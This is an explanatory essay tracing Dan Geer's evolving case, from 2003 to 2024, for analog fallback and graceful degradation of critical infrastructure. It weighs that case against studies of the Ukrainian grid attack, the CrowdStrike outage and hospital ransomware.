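# Dan Geer on resilience, analog fallback and graceful degradation of critical systems

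## Who is Dan Geer, and how did his case for analog fallback develop?

Dan Geer (Daniel E. Geer, Jr.) is an American computer security analyst and a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. The milestones he likes to list begin in 1988 with the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix screens, and Kerberos, which lets two parties on an untrusted network prove their identities to each other. Both came from MIT's Project Athena, where he managed technical development. He later started an information security consultancy on Wall Street, led the USENIX Association of computing professionals and created the Index of Cyber Security, which tracks whether practitioners think risk is rising. Since at least 2012 he has also argued that societies should keep manual methods of running the systems they depend on, because these do not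 fail together with the digital ones.

Geer has used a 2002 outage at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital to show what is at stake. On November 13, the hospital's computers went down completely after researchers inadvertently flooded them with shared data, and the staff worked on paper for four days. Hospitals are part of critical infrastructure, the systems a society most depends on, such as power, water, payments and communications. Paper was the hospital's analog fallback, a manual, mechanical or paper way of doing a job that still works when the digital way fails. Because the hospital kept going, it also showed graceful degradation, the engineering term for a system's ability to continue at reduced capacity after a failure instead of stopping altogether. The fallback depended on staff who knew how to work on paper. Geer wrote that doctors and laboratory staff over fifty could cope because they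 had worked that way before, but most of the others could not.

His diagnosis of why such failures matter has hardly changed since 2010, but he has kept revising his proposed remedy. He holds that risk comes from dependence and that security is "the absence of unmitigatable surprise". Surprises will come, in his view, and a secure system has a mitigation ready. He repeated a chain of reasoning on this point nearly word for word in 2012, 2014 and 2018.

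### Uniform software and its price, 2003

On September 24, 2003, Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a 25-page report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They called that dominance a "monoculture", a word from farming, where one blight can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. If nearly every computer runs the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it nearly everywhere. Their remedy was to use more kinds of software. In a passage that eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* later quoted, they called on society to become "less dependent on a single operating system from a single vendor".

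A day after the report was published, Geer was no longer chief technology officer of AtStake, a security consultancy whose customers included Microsoft. According to HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003), AtStake would not say whether he had resigned or been dismissed, but called his part in the report "not sanctioned"; one person familiar with the matter said executives had fired him by telephone. Both companies denied that Microsoft had asked for his departure. However, Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, wrote that AtStake had announced the firing and that Geer was surprised by it.

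The report was paid for by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had an interest in the conclusion because its members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals. Chris Wysopal, AtStake's research director, also objected to the substance, telling reporters that security was "much more complicated than focusing on this one issue". Three years later, eWeek judged the report prescient because Microsoft had become a huge target for hackers. That supports the report's claim that attackers target widely used systems, but not its warning of "massive, cascading failures", since a popular target can suffer years of ordinary attacks without such a failure.

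### Working while damaged, 2010

Seven years later, in *Cybersecurity and National Policy*, Geer (2010) was more sympathetic to people who buy uniform software. He conceded that making systems almost entirely alike is the only hope of managing them consistently. An organization that does so has decided to accept a small chance of disaster over the certainty of endless inconsistency. He still thought the danger of cascade failure, a failure that spreads from one system to those that depend on it, was grave enough to count as a matter of national security. He put any mechanism that must by its nature be a single point in the same category, such as the red telephone on the President's desk. Having twenty-three red telephones would be far worse than having one, so the only option is to pay for layers of protection around the one.

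In his 2010 essay, Geer set a different goal. He took it as an axiom that opponents had already penetrated American systems at every level and would do so again, so the aim had to be to absorb risk rather than avoid it. He defined absorption as "the ability to operate in degraded states", which is the closest he comes to the engineers' term "graceful degradation". He also suggested a rule that "no system may fail silently", because nobody can repair a failure that nobody has noticed. He modeled it on the state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked.

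Geer did not say in the essay how a damaged system should keep running, and he did not mention paper or manual controls. One reason may be that he then saw society's dependence on computers as "inestimably irreversible". If that is right, there is little point in asking people to depend on computers less, and it is more sensible to prepare for the damage. He also did not expect customers to pay for this preparation, because he saw no demand for security among the public or in government.

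### The people who stay offline, 2012

Geer proposed a limit on dependence after all in a May 2012 conference keynote in Denver, which he abridged for the USENIX magazine *;login:* that August. He started from a Pew Research Center survey that found that one in five American adults did not use the Internet and that almost half of those thought it irrelevant to them. He called such people "rejectionists". They cannot really escape the Internet, because the shops and banks they deal with are online, and anyone who depends on someone who depends on the Internet depends on it too. Television is different, because a household that never bought a set is unaffected when a neighbor's breaks.

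But Geer's central thesis in the essay is that the rejectionists benefit everyone else. As long as institutions have to accommodate them, older and simpler ways of doing things stay in use, which "bounds dependence". For example, a bank that must answer letters must employ someone who can read and act on them. Those ways of working share no cause of failure with the connected world, so they remain available when it goes down. If society pressed the last holdouts into going online, it would lose this fallback. Geer answered "YES" to the question of whether society should preserve manual means for the holdouts' sake.

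He admitted in the same passage that he did not yet have "a fully working model". The most important gap is scale. Counters and clerks sized for the tenth of the population that wants nothing from the Internet could not serve the other nine-tenths on the morning after a failure. But they would preserve useful knowledge of how to do the job without a network, which the older doctors at Beth Israel had and the younger ones lacked.

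### Two answers in one talk, 2014

Geer brought the argument to a much larger audience on August 6, 2014, in his keynote at Black Hat, a major conference for security professionals in Las Vegas. *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014) set out ten policy proposals, though he warned that none was fully formed. Two of them deal with fallback, and they are in tension with each other.

The fifth is on "fall backs and resiliency", which he called "too complicated for one policy". His example was cryptography. Engineers want to be able to switch encryption algorithms when the one in use proves unsafe. To allow that, they must build the second algorithm into both ends of the connection from the start, with a way for either end to force the change. Arguably the result is one larger and more complicated algorithm. He said that "perhaps mandating pre-deployed fallbacks is a bad idea entirely".

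Geer showed that repairing devices remotely carries its own risk. An embedded computer with no remote maintenance connection can be fixed only in person, and some of these devices can't even be found. But if there is a connection, a skilled attacker will seize it and use it to stay in control. Home routers already had this problem. Their software was typically four or five years old, and an attacker who took over enough of them could order them all to jam the network and then erase themselves. Buying replacements would not help much, since the new routers in shops would probably have the same flaws. Geer settled for what he called baby steps: a device that can't be updated should be certain to stop working by a fixed date, and one that can be updated should be able to refuse a command.

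Geer was far less hesitant in the tenth proposal, on the merging of the physical and digital worlds. The custodian of his retirement account, a federal accounts-payable office and his employer's payroll service had all stopped accepting instructions by paper letter. Geer said each had created a critical dependence on the Internet and had doubtless lost its own ability "to fall back to what worked for a century before". He now wanted institutions to accommodate "old methods" as well as the people who reject new ones. He ended by demanding that whoever runs a system the government officially classes as critical infrastructure should have to prove that it can work "in the absence of the Internet", on the model of the stress tests regulators gave banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

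Geer did not reconcile the two proposals in the talk. Much of the conflict disappears because the fifth concerns fallbacks that engineers would have to add to software, while the tenth mostly concerns existing fallbacks that an institution need only keep. Keeping a clerk to open the mail costs a salary but doesn't add complexity to software, as a second algorithm would. Some conflict remains, because a utility that scrapped its manual controls years ago would have to build a fallback in advance, on government orders, to pass Geer's test, and he had just doubted that kind of mandate.

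The test is also less strict than it may sound. A power plant run entirely by software on a private network, with no manual control, could pass because it could operate without the Internet.

### An analog option in regular use, 2018

Four years later, Geer argued that the fallback had to be analog, not merely offline. His central thesis in *A Rubicon*, an essay the Hoover Institution published in 2018, was that "an accessible, continuously exercised analog option" is essential both to national security and to a society that includes everyone. He backed a Senate bill, S. 79, which he described as a move toward running the most critical infrastructures by "analog, disconnected means".

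The requirement that the fallback be "continuously exercised" was also new, and it addresses the weakness that the hospital outage exposed. Geer compared the fallback to theater exits, which protect the audience only if there are enough of them and somebody has tested them. A written procedure that no one under fifty has ever carried out would not meet the requirement.

He also made a new argument about timing. The non-digital mechanisms that still exist are "fully amortized", meaning that earlier generations have already paid for them. Keeping them costs comparatively little, but once they have decayed, no country could afford to rebuild them. Countries that went straight to digital systems lack this fallback and will never have it. In 2010 Geer had called dependence irreversible, but now he thought that the non-digital world was "still reasonably pervasive and salvageable, but not for long".

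Geer's case is less developed on cost than on other points. Earlier generations paid for the buildings, switches and paper procedures, but not for the staff hours needed to keep exercising them, which recur every year. Geer called the inefficiency of manual means "a cheap price to pay" but gave no figure.

In 2012, Geer's main reason for accommodating the offline minority was that they made everyone else safer. In 2018, he treated their freedom to live a full life without digital services as an aim equal to national security, and insisted that the country would get both or neither. In *Hard Choices*, from 2020, he called analog fallback the most telling of the choices he discussed.

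### Back to monopoly, 2024

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. A week later, Geer (2024) wrote in *It Is Time to Act*, a short essay for the website Lawfare, that there was nothing new to say and that people had known for twenty years that this was coming. The 2003 report had appeared about twenty years earlier. When an interviewer asked him about the twenty years in The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, he began his answer by naming dependence as the source of risk.

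The essay extends the 2003 argument about market power. Geer wrote that markets tend to shrink to three general suppliers, and that specialist firms serving all three then create shared risks that none of the three can see. Breaking up the largest company would not remove such risks. He concluded that security policy and competition policy are now one subject, since no society can rule out cascade failures while it lets any technology become universal. He did not expect firms to act on their own. Perfect reliability would require systems that never fail or that recover instantly, and neither brings in money, especially when rivals compete on the speed of innovation. Schneier (2026), one of his co-authors from 2003, gave the same kind of explanation in *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, finding no attack and no common technical fault behind a week of failures at Microsoft, Apple, United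 Airlines, several banks and the Federal Aviation Administration.

Geer has become much more willing to support mandates. In 2010 he expected that regulating software quality would simply drive the business to China, and he said a ban on silent failure "might be possible". In 2014 he wondered aloud whether requiring fallbacks in advance was a mistake. By 2018 he wanted the law to guarantee a life outside the digital world where necessary. In 2024 he held that society must require both an end to silent failure and "pre-built, testable mitigations" for the failures it can detect.

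The 2024 essay does not mention paper, manual controls or anything analog, but it does not withdraw the 2018 position either. A manual procedure that staff rehearse would meet the new requirement, and so would a purely digital one, such as a tested way to return every machine to the previous day's software.

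## Why does Geer think efficiency makes systems fragile?

Geer's answer is that the pursuit of efficiency leaves society with a single way of doing each job, and that nobody can see how many other things depend on it. He spread the argument over his 2014 talk, his 2018 essay and his 2024 essay. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Risk comes from dependence.
2. Dependence is transitive, so risk is too. A shop that takes cards depends on the card network's data center. Geer calls this indirect reach interdependence.
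3. Complexity hides interdependence. The shopkeeper has probably never heard of the data center, and doesn't know that the pharmacy next door depends on it as well.
4. Hidden interdependence makes extreme events likelier. Failures that looked separate turn out to have one cause, so they arrive together. Statisticians say that losses of this kind have a heavy tail: most days are quiet, but the worst are far worse than past experience suggests.
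5. Efficiency removes the alternatives. Whether a government or a market picks the cheapest mechanism, the others fall out of use and everyone comes to depend on the one that is left.

For the fifth step, Geer borrowed from the economist Ronald Coase, who observed in 1937 that a firm grows until coordinating work inside it costs more than buying the work outside. The Internet made both cheaper. Geer gave no figures, but he thinks it cut the cost of internal coordination more, which let firms consolidate around the world faster than ever before.

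He also described a feedback loop. Nobody can estimate society's total dependence on digital systems, so people underestimate it and secure those systems only for the short term. Their repairs make known failures rarer. After a long period without failures, people assume they are safe and depend on the systems even more, so the next failure affects more people.

One link in the loop is weaker than Geer suggests, because people can overestimate something they can't measure as easily as they can underestimate it. His third step strengthens this link, since people don't count dependences they don't know about and so probably tend to underestimate. The loop is also hard to test, because both a quiet decade and a disaster are consistent with it.

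### Why spare copies are not enough

The usual defense against failure is redundancy, which means keeping spare copies of the same mechanism. It works well against random faults, because these strike one copy at a time. Geer's examples in his interview with The Cipher Brief were a knocked-down telephone pole and a fiber cable dug up by a backhoe. But an intelligent attacker, whom he calls a "sentient opponent", can reuse what he learned from breaking the first copy. Against such attackers, Geer wants diversity of mechanism, which means different ways of doing the same job that do not share causes of failure.

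Suppose a water company has three identical pump controllers and needs only one of them to work. (The numbers here are illustrative, not Geer's.) Each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million days. If they also share a software flaw with a 0.1% daily chance of stopping all of them at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth identical controller would barely change it. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

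Extra copies protect the company against losing its customer records, but they can also make the records easier to steal. If the company keeps a copy on each of 100 servers, a thief needs to break into only one. A thief who tries them all, with an independent 1% chance of success at each, gets the records about 63% of the time, compared with 1% if there is only one server.

Finally, suppose the company can move water with an electronic controller or a hand-operated valve, and an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each. To stop the water, he must defeat both, and his chance of doing so is 1% if the two are independent. With two identical controllers, his chance would still be 10% if the method that beats one also beats the other. But diversity raises the risk when defeating either mechanism is enough to do damage, because his chance is then 19%, compared with 10% for one mechanism alone.

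Geer distinguishes accidents from attacks, but judging by these numbers, the distinction that matters seems to be between failures with separate causes and failures with a shared one. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, and spare Windows machines running the same software did not protect against it. Geer wrote a week later that redundancy makes random faults less likely to become global ones, which is true only if the copies fail independently. In 2014 he had already quoted a warning about this from a government text on software assurance, which described design faults that make identical copies fail under identical conditions.

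A cascade failure, unlike a common-mode failure, spreads from one system to the next. Geer's example in *Monoculture* (2003), a magazine exchange with Dave Aucsmith, is an attack that turns a victim computer into an attacker. It spreads most easily when all the machines are alike. He later compared stopping a cascade to stopping a forest fire, which takes a strip of ground with nothing to burn. Adding identical spares would not help, because the cascade would spread to them too.

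Buying from several suppliers does not guarantee such a strip. In 2018 Geer pointed to KRACK, an attack to which Wi-Fi products were vulnerable because they complied with the WPA2 security standard. He also cited Meltdown and Spectre, flaws shared by the top chipmakers' processors. He likened this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same trait because they live under the same conditions.

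### Preventing failures or repairing them quickly

Geer's two routes to perfect reliability, never failing and recovering instantly, correspond to an infinite mean time between failures (MTBF) and a mean time to repair (MTTR) of zero. The standard formula for availability, the share of time a system works, combines the two measures:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

With 1,000 hours between failures and 10 hours for each repair, a system works 99.0% of the time. Halving the repair time to 5 hours raises that to 99.5%. Doubling the time between failures to 2,000 hours has the same effect, because the percentage depends only on the ratio of the two times. The choice may still matter to users, since a hospital with six hours of battery power can keep running through a five-hour blackout but not a ten-hour one.

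Repair time includes the time before anyone notices the failure. If the fault in this example goes unnoticed for 90 hours, the 10-hour repair becomes a 100-hour outage and availability falls to 91%. This is a good reason for Geer's rule against silent failure. His definition of security as the absence of unmitigable surprise already implies the rule, and in 2024 he ranked it above having no failures at all. Silent failures are common in his field. Unrelated third parties, not the victims, discover 70–80% of data breaches, according to a Verizon report Geer cited in 2014.

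Both routes work equally well in the formula, so the choice depends on which one is achievable. For Geer, that depends on whether software flaws are sparse or dense, a question he credits to Schneier. Fixing one flaw makes an attacker's job noticeably harder if a program has six, but has no detectable effect if it has six thousand. In 2014 Geer believed that flaws were sparse enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them.

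By the time of the Cipher Brief interview, Geer no longer claimed to know whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, he said, finding them is worth the money as long as programmers aren't adding new ones faster. If they are dense, the search is a waste and gives a false sense of progress. Since nobody knows which is true, a prudent planner should prepare for the worst case and aim for instant recovery. This reasoning is sound in that quick recovery helps in both cases, but recovery cannot bring back stolen data or undo an explosion, so planners still have to rely mainly on prevention for harms like those. Geer himself warned in 2018 that instant repair may require taking people out of the loop.

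The evidence on whether software flaws are sparse or dense is mixed. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) reviewed two older studies. Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system through 15 releases and found that people reported fewer and fewer flaws in its original code, although the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found that flaws in two popular web servers were discovered at a roughly steady rate, as one would expect if they were not running out.

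Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos then offered a proof that they say resolves the debate. Their 622-line program starts with 11 flaws and adds a module with five more each time it runs, so it has 11 + 5*k* flaws after *k* runs, with no upper limit. This proves that a program designed to keep adding flawed code can contain unlimited flaws, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many there are in a web browser. Their survey of exploitation is more useful for Geer's question. Fewer than 6% of published flaws are ever exploited, so the number of flaws may matter less than whether defenders find the few that attackers would use.

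*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) uses a simple equation to show that searching for flaws can be worthwhile even if they never run out, which makes the choice less stark than Geer suggests. The number of hidden flaws grows as programmers introduce new ones, and shrinks as people discover flaws or retire the code that contains them. If nobody adds new flaws, the number eventually falls to zero. If programmers keep adding them at a constant rate, it settles above zero, at a level that depends on how hard people search. Doubling the rate at which searchers find each hidden flaw would in time halve that level, other things being equal.

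The best recent test of whether software flaws are sparse or dense began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model much better than public models at finding such flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and still fixed them as quickly as before. By June they were disclosing over four times their 2025 average, with no sign that the supply was running out. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change. If the firms had been using up the attackers' supply, that number should have started to fall. But a few months may be too short to see a fall,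 and Mosk could count only disclosed flaws, so the question remains open.

### Is the link between efficiency and risk settled?

Geer told The Cipher Brief, in an interview the news aggregator Cyber Tzar lists under December 11, 2024, that it is "a settled issue" that pursuing efficiency creates risk. Moments later he called it "if not true, at least a reasonable assumption". He also said that nobody has a good measure of how fragile a software system is. He would welcome even an ordinal scale, which would only rank systems by fragility, but he did not know how to get one. Without such a measure, it is hard to see how anyone could have settled the issue for software.

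He had been just as confident in 2018, when he wrote that "we already know" that efficiency works against resilience. His main source was a 2014 meeting of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. The meeting's summary, Santa Fe Institute's *Are Optimization and Efficiency the Enemies of Robustness and Resilience?* (2014), mentions only "suggestive evidence". The program in Santa Fe Institute's *Topical Meeting* lists Geer as a speaker.

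Another speaker, John Doyle, had helped develop the theory that best supports Geer. Doyle and Jean Carlson argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems designed for high performance cope well with the hazards their designers expected but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected shocks. Their standard example is a forester who wants to harvest as much timber as possible from a forest where sparks can start fires. Firebreaks take up land that could grow timber, so the forester puts many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. The average harvest is high, but a spark in an unlikely place burns a very large area.

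Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved this model exactly and found the heavy tail that Geer's fourth step predicts. On a flat map, a fire twice as large is only about 2.8 times as rare. When they had the forester give extra weight to avoiding very large losses, fires that destroy the whole forest were eliminated, and the average harvest fell only from 90.4% of the forest to between 90.0% and 88.8%, depending on how cautious the forester was. They warned that caution could reduce average output more in other models. In this one, the danger came from optimizing only the average, which supports Geer's milder claim in the interview that focusing "solely on efficiency" creates risk.

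Real road networks give less support to a general trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017), in *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, modeled traffic in 40 American urban areas and then disabled 5% of the road links at random. Los Angeles and San Francisco have similar delays on a normal day, but the disruption added 9.5% to delays in Los Angeles and 56% in San Francisco. Across the 40 areas, normal efficiency did not predict how well an area coped. However, the study defined efficiency as short delays for drivers, not low spending on roads. A city can have short delays because it paid for spare capacity, which is the sort of inefficiency Geer wants to keep.

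The road study ranks cities by fragility, which is what Geer wants to do for software. Its ranking is possible because a road map shows every link, but no map shows the hidden dependencies in a large software system. In *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, Wei and Zhou (2026) examined a more general measure from ecology. It divides a network's structure into efficiency and redundancy, and scores the network at zero if it has only one of them. The score peaks when efficiency makes up about 37% of the total. Wei and Zhou proved that networks with at least three nodes can reach this peak, but they do not offer the measure as an immediate engineering tool. It would also miss what worries Geer most, because it uses only the flows between nodes and so counts two routes as alternatives even if the same faulty software controls both.

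### When uniform systems are safer

Aucsmith replied to Geer in *Monoculture* that "diversity has a cost". An airline standardizes its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Geer's side of the exchange contains a partial answer, that uniformity has hidden costs too. A farmer who grows a single crop needs more and more pesticide, and a company with identical computers needs more and more work from its system administrators.

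Schneier signed the 2003 monopoly report with Geer but later found three flaws in its reasoning (Schneier, 2010, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*). Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defenses, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires more expertise, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Finally, two systems are hardly more diverse than one, and an attacker can enter the network through whichever is weaker, as in the water company's 19% case.

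Uniformity also makes repair faster. According to Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007), the US Air Force cut its network patching time from 57 days to less than 72 hours after it adopted a standard Windows configuration. This is awkward for Geer, who wants both diversity and fast repair. But a system that can deliver a patch to every machine within hours can deliver a mistake just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's system did.

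Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but the copies are diversified automatically. For example, each computer can arrange its memory differently, so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. This keeps most of the savings and makes an attacker's work harder. It would not help against an error in the program's logic, which every copy contains.

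Uniform systems are the better choice when one break-in anywhere is enough to do the damage, or when an organization has too few experts to maintain several systems well. Geer is right when a service must keep running and a single fault could stop every system that provides it. The scale of standardization also matters. It makes sense for one airline to standardize on one aircraft, but if every airline chose the same one, a single defect could ground them all.

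A water company can also have some of both by running identical computers that it patches quickly and keeping a valve that staff can turn by hand. Schneier's objection to a second operating system mostly doesn't apply to the valve, because the valve gives an attacker no new way into the network.

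## What would Geer keep, and do manual fallbacks work?

In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, Geer declined to list the analog systems he would keep, because any list would be incomplete and would mislead readers about how much needs saving. He compared these systems to endangered species, which zoos and tissue samples do little to help once they have lost their habitat. A manual procedure likewise survives only where people still have a reason to use it.

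People who refuse digital services give organizations a reason to keep manual ones running. Customers who pay cash or write letters create a steady minimum demand for cashiers and mailrooms, similar to what electricity planners call base load on a grid. Geer extended the logic of antitrust to argue that the law should protect these customers' choice: "If a company should not hold a monopoly, then neither should a technology." His simplest example of the change he wanted to stop was a newsletter that moves from the mail to a website and then to Facebook alone.

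### Cash and the right to opt out

Geer's one worked example was cash. In 2018, by his account, Massachusetts was the only state that required merchants to accept it. New Jersey and Rhode Island passed similar laws in 2019, and Colorado followed in 2021. No federal statute requires a private business to take notes or coins, according to the Federal Reserve. In Australia, a national rule has required larger fuel and grocery retailers to accept cash for most in-person purchases of up to A$500 since January 2026.

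Few people in Sweden still pay in cash. Since 2021 the country's largest banks have had to maintain places where customers can withdraw it, but the law does not require shops to accept it. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, also set July 2026 as the target for letting people buy essential goods by card while the network is down. Offline card payments would let shops keep trading without cash during a network failure, but they would not work in a long power cut.

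Cash has limits in a power cut too. When Spain and Portugal lost electricity on April 28, 2025, many shops that stayed open could take only cash, but customers who had none could not withdraw it from machines that had lost power. A law on cash preserves the means of payment and the cashier's habit of making change, but a shop also needs to look up prices and add up the bill, which may still depend on a computer.

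More fundamentally, opting out can preserve a fallback only where customers can see and choose the mechanism. Someone can insist on paying a water bill by check but can't choose to have the water pumped by hand, and hospital patients don't choose between paper and electronic charts. Operators of power, water and hospital systems therefore have to arrange practice with the fallbacks themselves.

### Testing operators as regulators test banks

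Geer's stress tests would fill that gap. In bank stress tests, regulators describe a hypothetical recession and make banks show that they would have enough capital to survive it. In one scenario Geer sketched, an organization loses a third of its network bandwidth while half of its desktop computers need reinstalling by hand.

Suppose a company has 10,000 desktops and a technician needs half an hour to reinstall one. Repairing half of them takes 2,500 hours of work, or five days for 50 technicians on ten-hour shifts. Each repair takes longer if the technicians download the software over the damaged network, which a company could miss if it had rehearsed the two problems separately.

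The test would measure recovery directly, so it wouldn't need a general measure of software fragility, which Geer says nobody has. But its value depends on the scenario. If a regulator tests only for a loss of bandwidth, it could approve an operator that cannot survive a power failure.

### What governments have done

S. 79, the bill Geer endorsed as a step toward analog operation, was much more modest than his description of it. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the bill, describes a two-year pilot program in the national laboratories. Energy companies could volunteer to help evaluate ways to isolate their control systems, including the use of "analog and nondigital control systems". The bill authorized $11.5 million, gave agencies no new power to regulate, and protected companies from liability for not participating.

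S. 79 did not become law, but Congress enacted its successor in December 2019 as a section of the annual defense authorization act. The US Code text on the website CustomsMobile still lists analog controls among the technologies to evaluate.

The program's results provide little evidence about whether analog controls work. According to the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*, the program produced a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for electric utilities' control networks, 20 categories of vulnerability in industrial control systems, and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering". The department lists no separate evaluation of analog controls among the main results and describes the final report as "coming soon".

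The engineering strategy is the closest of these to Geer's aim. The Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes it as using engineering design to limit the damage a cyberattack can do. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the software commands. The valve can prevent an explosion, but Geer wants a fallback to keep the plant running, and the valve cannot do that.

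In February 2024 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, proposed something closer to Geer's stress tests in its report *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience*. The council wanted each sector to define the minimum service it must deliver even under attack. It also proposed stress testing and indicators that include how well an operator can work without the Internet and switch to manual operation. These recommendations to the President did not bind any operator.

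In May 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American operators on defending their systems, issued practical guidance based on similar ideas through an initiative called CI Fortify. On a page quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, Internet and vendors will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their control networks. It advises them to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practice "the transition to manual" in case isolation fails and equipment stops working. CISA modeled the guidance on Australian advice from 2025, so its similarity to Geer's proposals is not evidence that he influenced it.

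In July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance written with Australia's cyber agency and other partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) tells an operator to begin by identifying the systems and networks essential to its critical service. The operator then identifies its most important customers, such as military bases and "lifeline services", and sets a delivery target based on their needs, in megawatts or gallons per day. Next, it maps every connection to the essential systems and builds points where staff can cut those connections. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reported an Australian target of three months in complete disconnection.

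Much of the work is finding the hidden dependence that worries Geer. A control network may look separate but still get its clock signal, passwords or backups from the office network. The guidance recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of one may not expose everything it depends on. It also calls for operators to keep a printed copy of the plan.

CI Fortify is still mainly a plan for disconnected digital control. The guidance warns that isolation "will trigger manual processes" because it interrupts the messages that systems send each other, but an operator can follow most of the advice without having any hand-operated switches. The guidance itself doesn't oblige American operators to do any of it. CISA offers assessments to operators that take part, but the regional offices that play a key role in that work have lost many staff. In September 2026,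 *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had ended six of its free assessments because of workload. Whether or not those cuts affect CI Fortify, voluntary assessments by a short-staffed agency fall well short of the compulsory tests that banks face.

### Ukraine's grid, December 2015

The best evidence for manual fallback comes from an attack on three Ukrainian power distribution companies on December 23, 2015. The attackers took over operators' computers and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for about three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the American electricity industry's information-sharing center.

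The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within several hours without first having to remove the attackers or repair the computers. The Senate committee wrote that the attack "could well have been worse", and noted that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

Manual switching did not prevent the blackout or restore normal operation. The attackers had erased computers and overwritten the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not simply resume remote control. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported about two months after the attack that all three companies were still running under constrained operations. Closing breakers by hand worked partly because the equipment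 was intact and crews could reach it. It would have achieved little if the attackers had destroyed large transformers.

### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

Microsoft estimated that the faulty update CrowdStrike distributed on July 19, 2024 disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers crashed whenever they started, so they could not download the correction and technicians had to repair them individually. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. The outage resembled the desktop half of Geer's stress-test scenario.

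Manual methods kept some services going in the meantime. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and English doctors whose record system was down used paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Each of these tasks involves one passenger or patient at a time and requires little information.

Delta Air Lines staff could not assign crews by hand fast enough. The airline's crew-tracking system has to match pilots and flight attendants to aircraft while respecting their locations, qualifications and legal working hours, and each cancellation changes the problem for later flights. The system fell behind, and flights without crews could not leave even if staff wrote the boarding passes by hand. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at around $500 million.

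Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks from the Internet and found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. More than 200 of the affected services dealt directly with patient care. The scans could not show whether staff had a working fallback or whether any patients were harmed.

### Hospitals on paper

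Studies of ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, provide better evidence about patients. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) used Medicare records to study attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The number of patients fell by 17–25% in the first week, so most care continued, some of it on paper.

But the share of hospitalized Medicare patients who died in the hospital rose from about 3 in 100 normally to about 4 in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the period. They looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. A hospital under attack may send new patients elsewhere, and those who still come may be sicker than usual, which could skew the comparison.

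The study compares hospitals under attack with hospitals working normally, so it shows that the available fallback was worse than working computers. It cannot show how many people would have died with no fallback, or whether better-rehearsed staff would have lost fewer patients. Testing Geer's proposal requires the second comparison. Also, a nurse working on paper can start a new chart but cannot retrieve a patient's allergies or last month's scan from a locked database. A hospital can reduce this problem with printed summaries or an offline copy of its records, although the offline copy is a digital fallback.

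Some of the burden falls on other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments near a San Diego hospital group that attackers hit in May 2021. Compared with the weeks before, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled. These departments were part of the fallback, and they could help only because the attack had not reached them too.

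### Can societies afford to keep manual systems?

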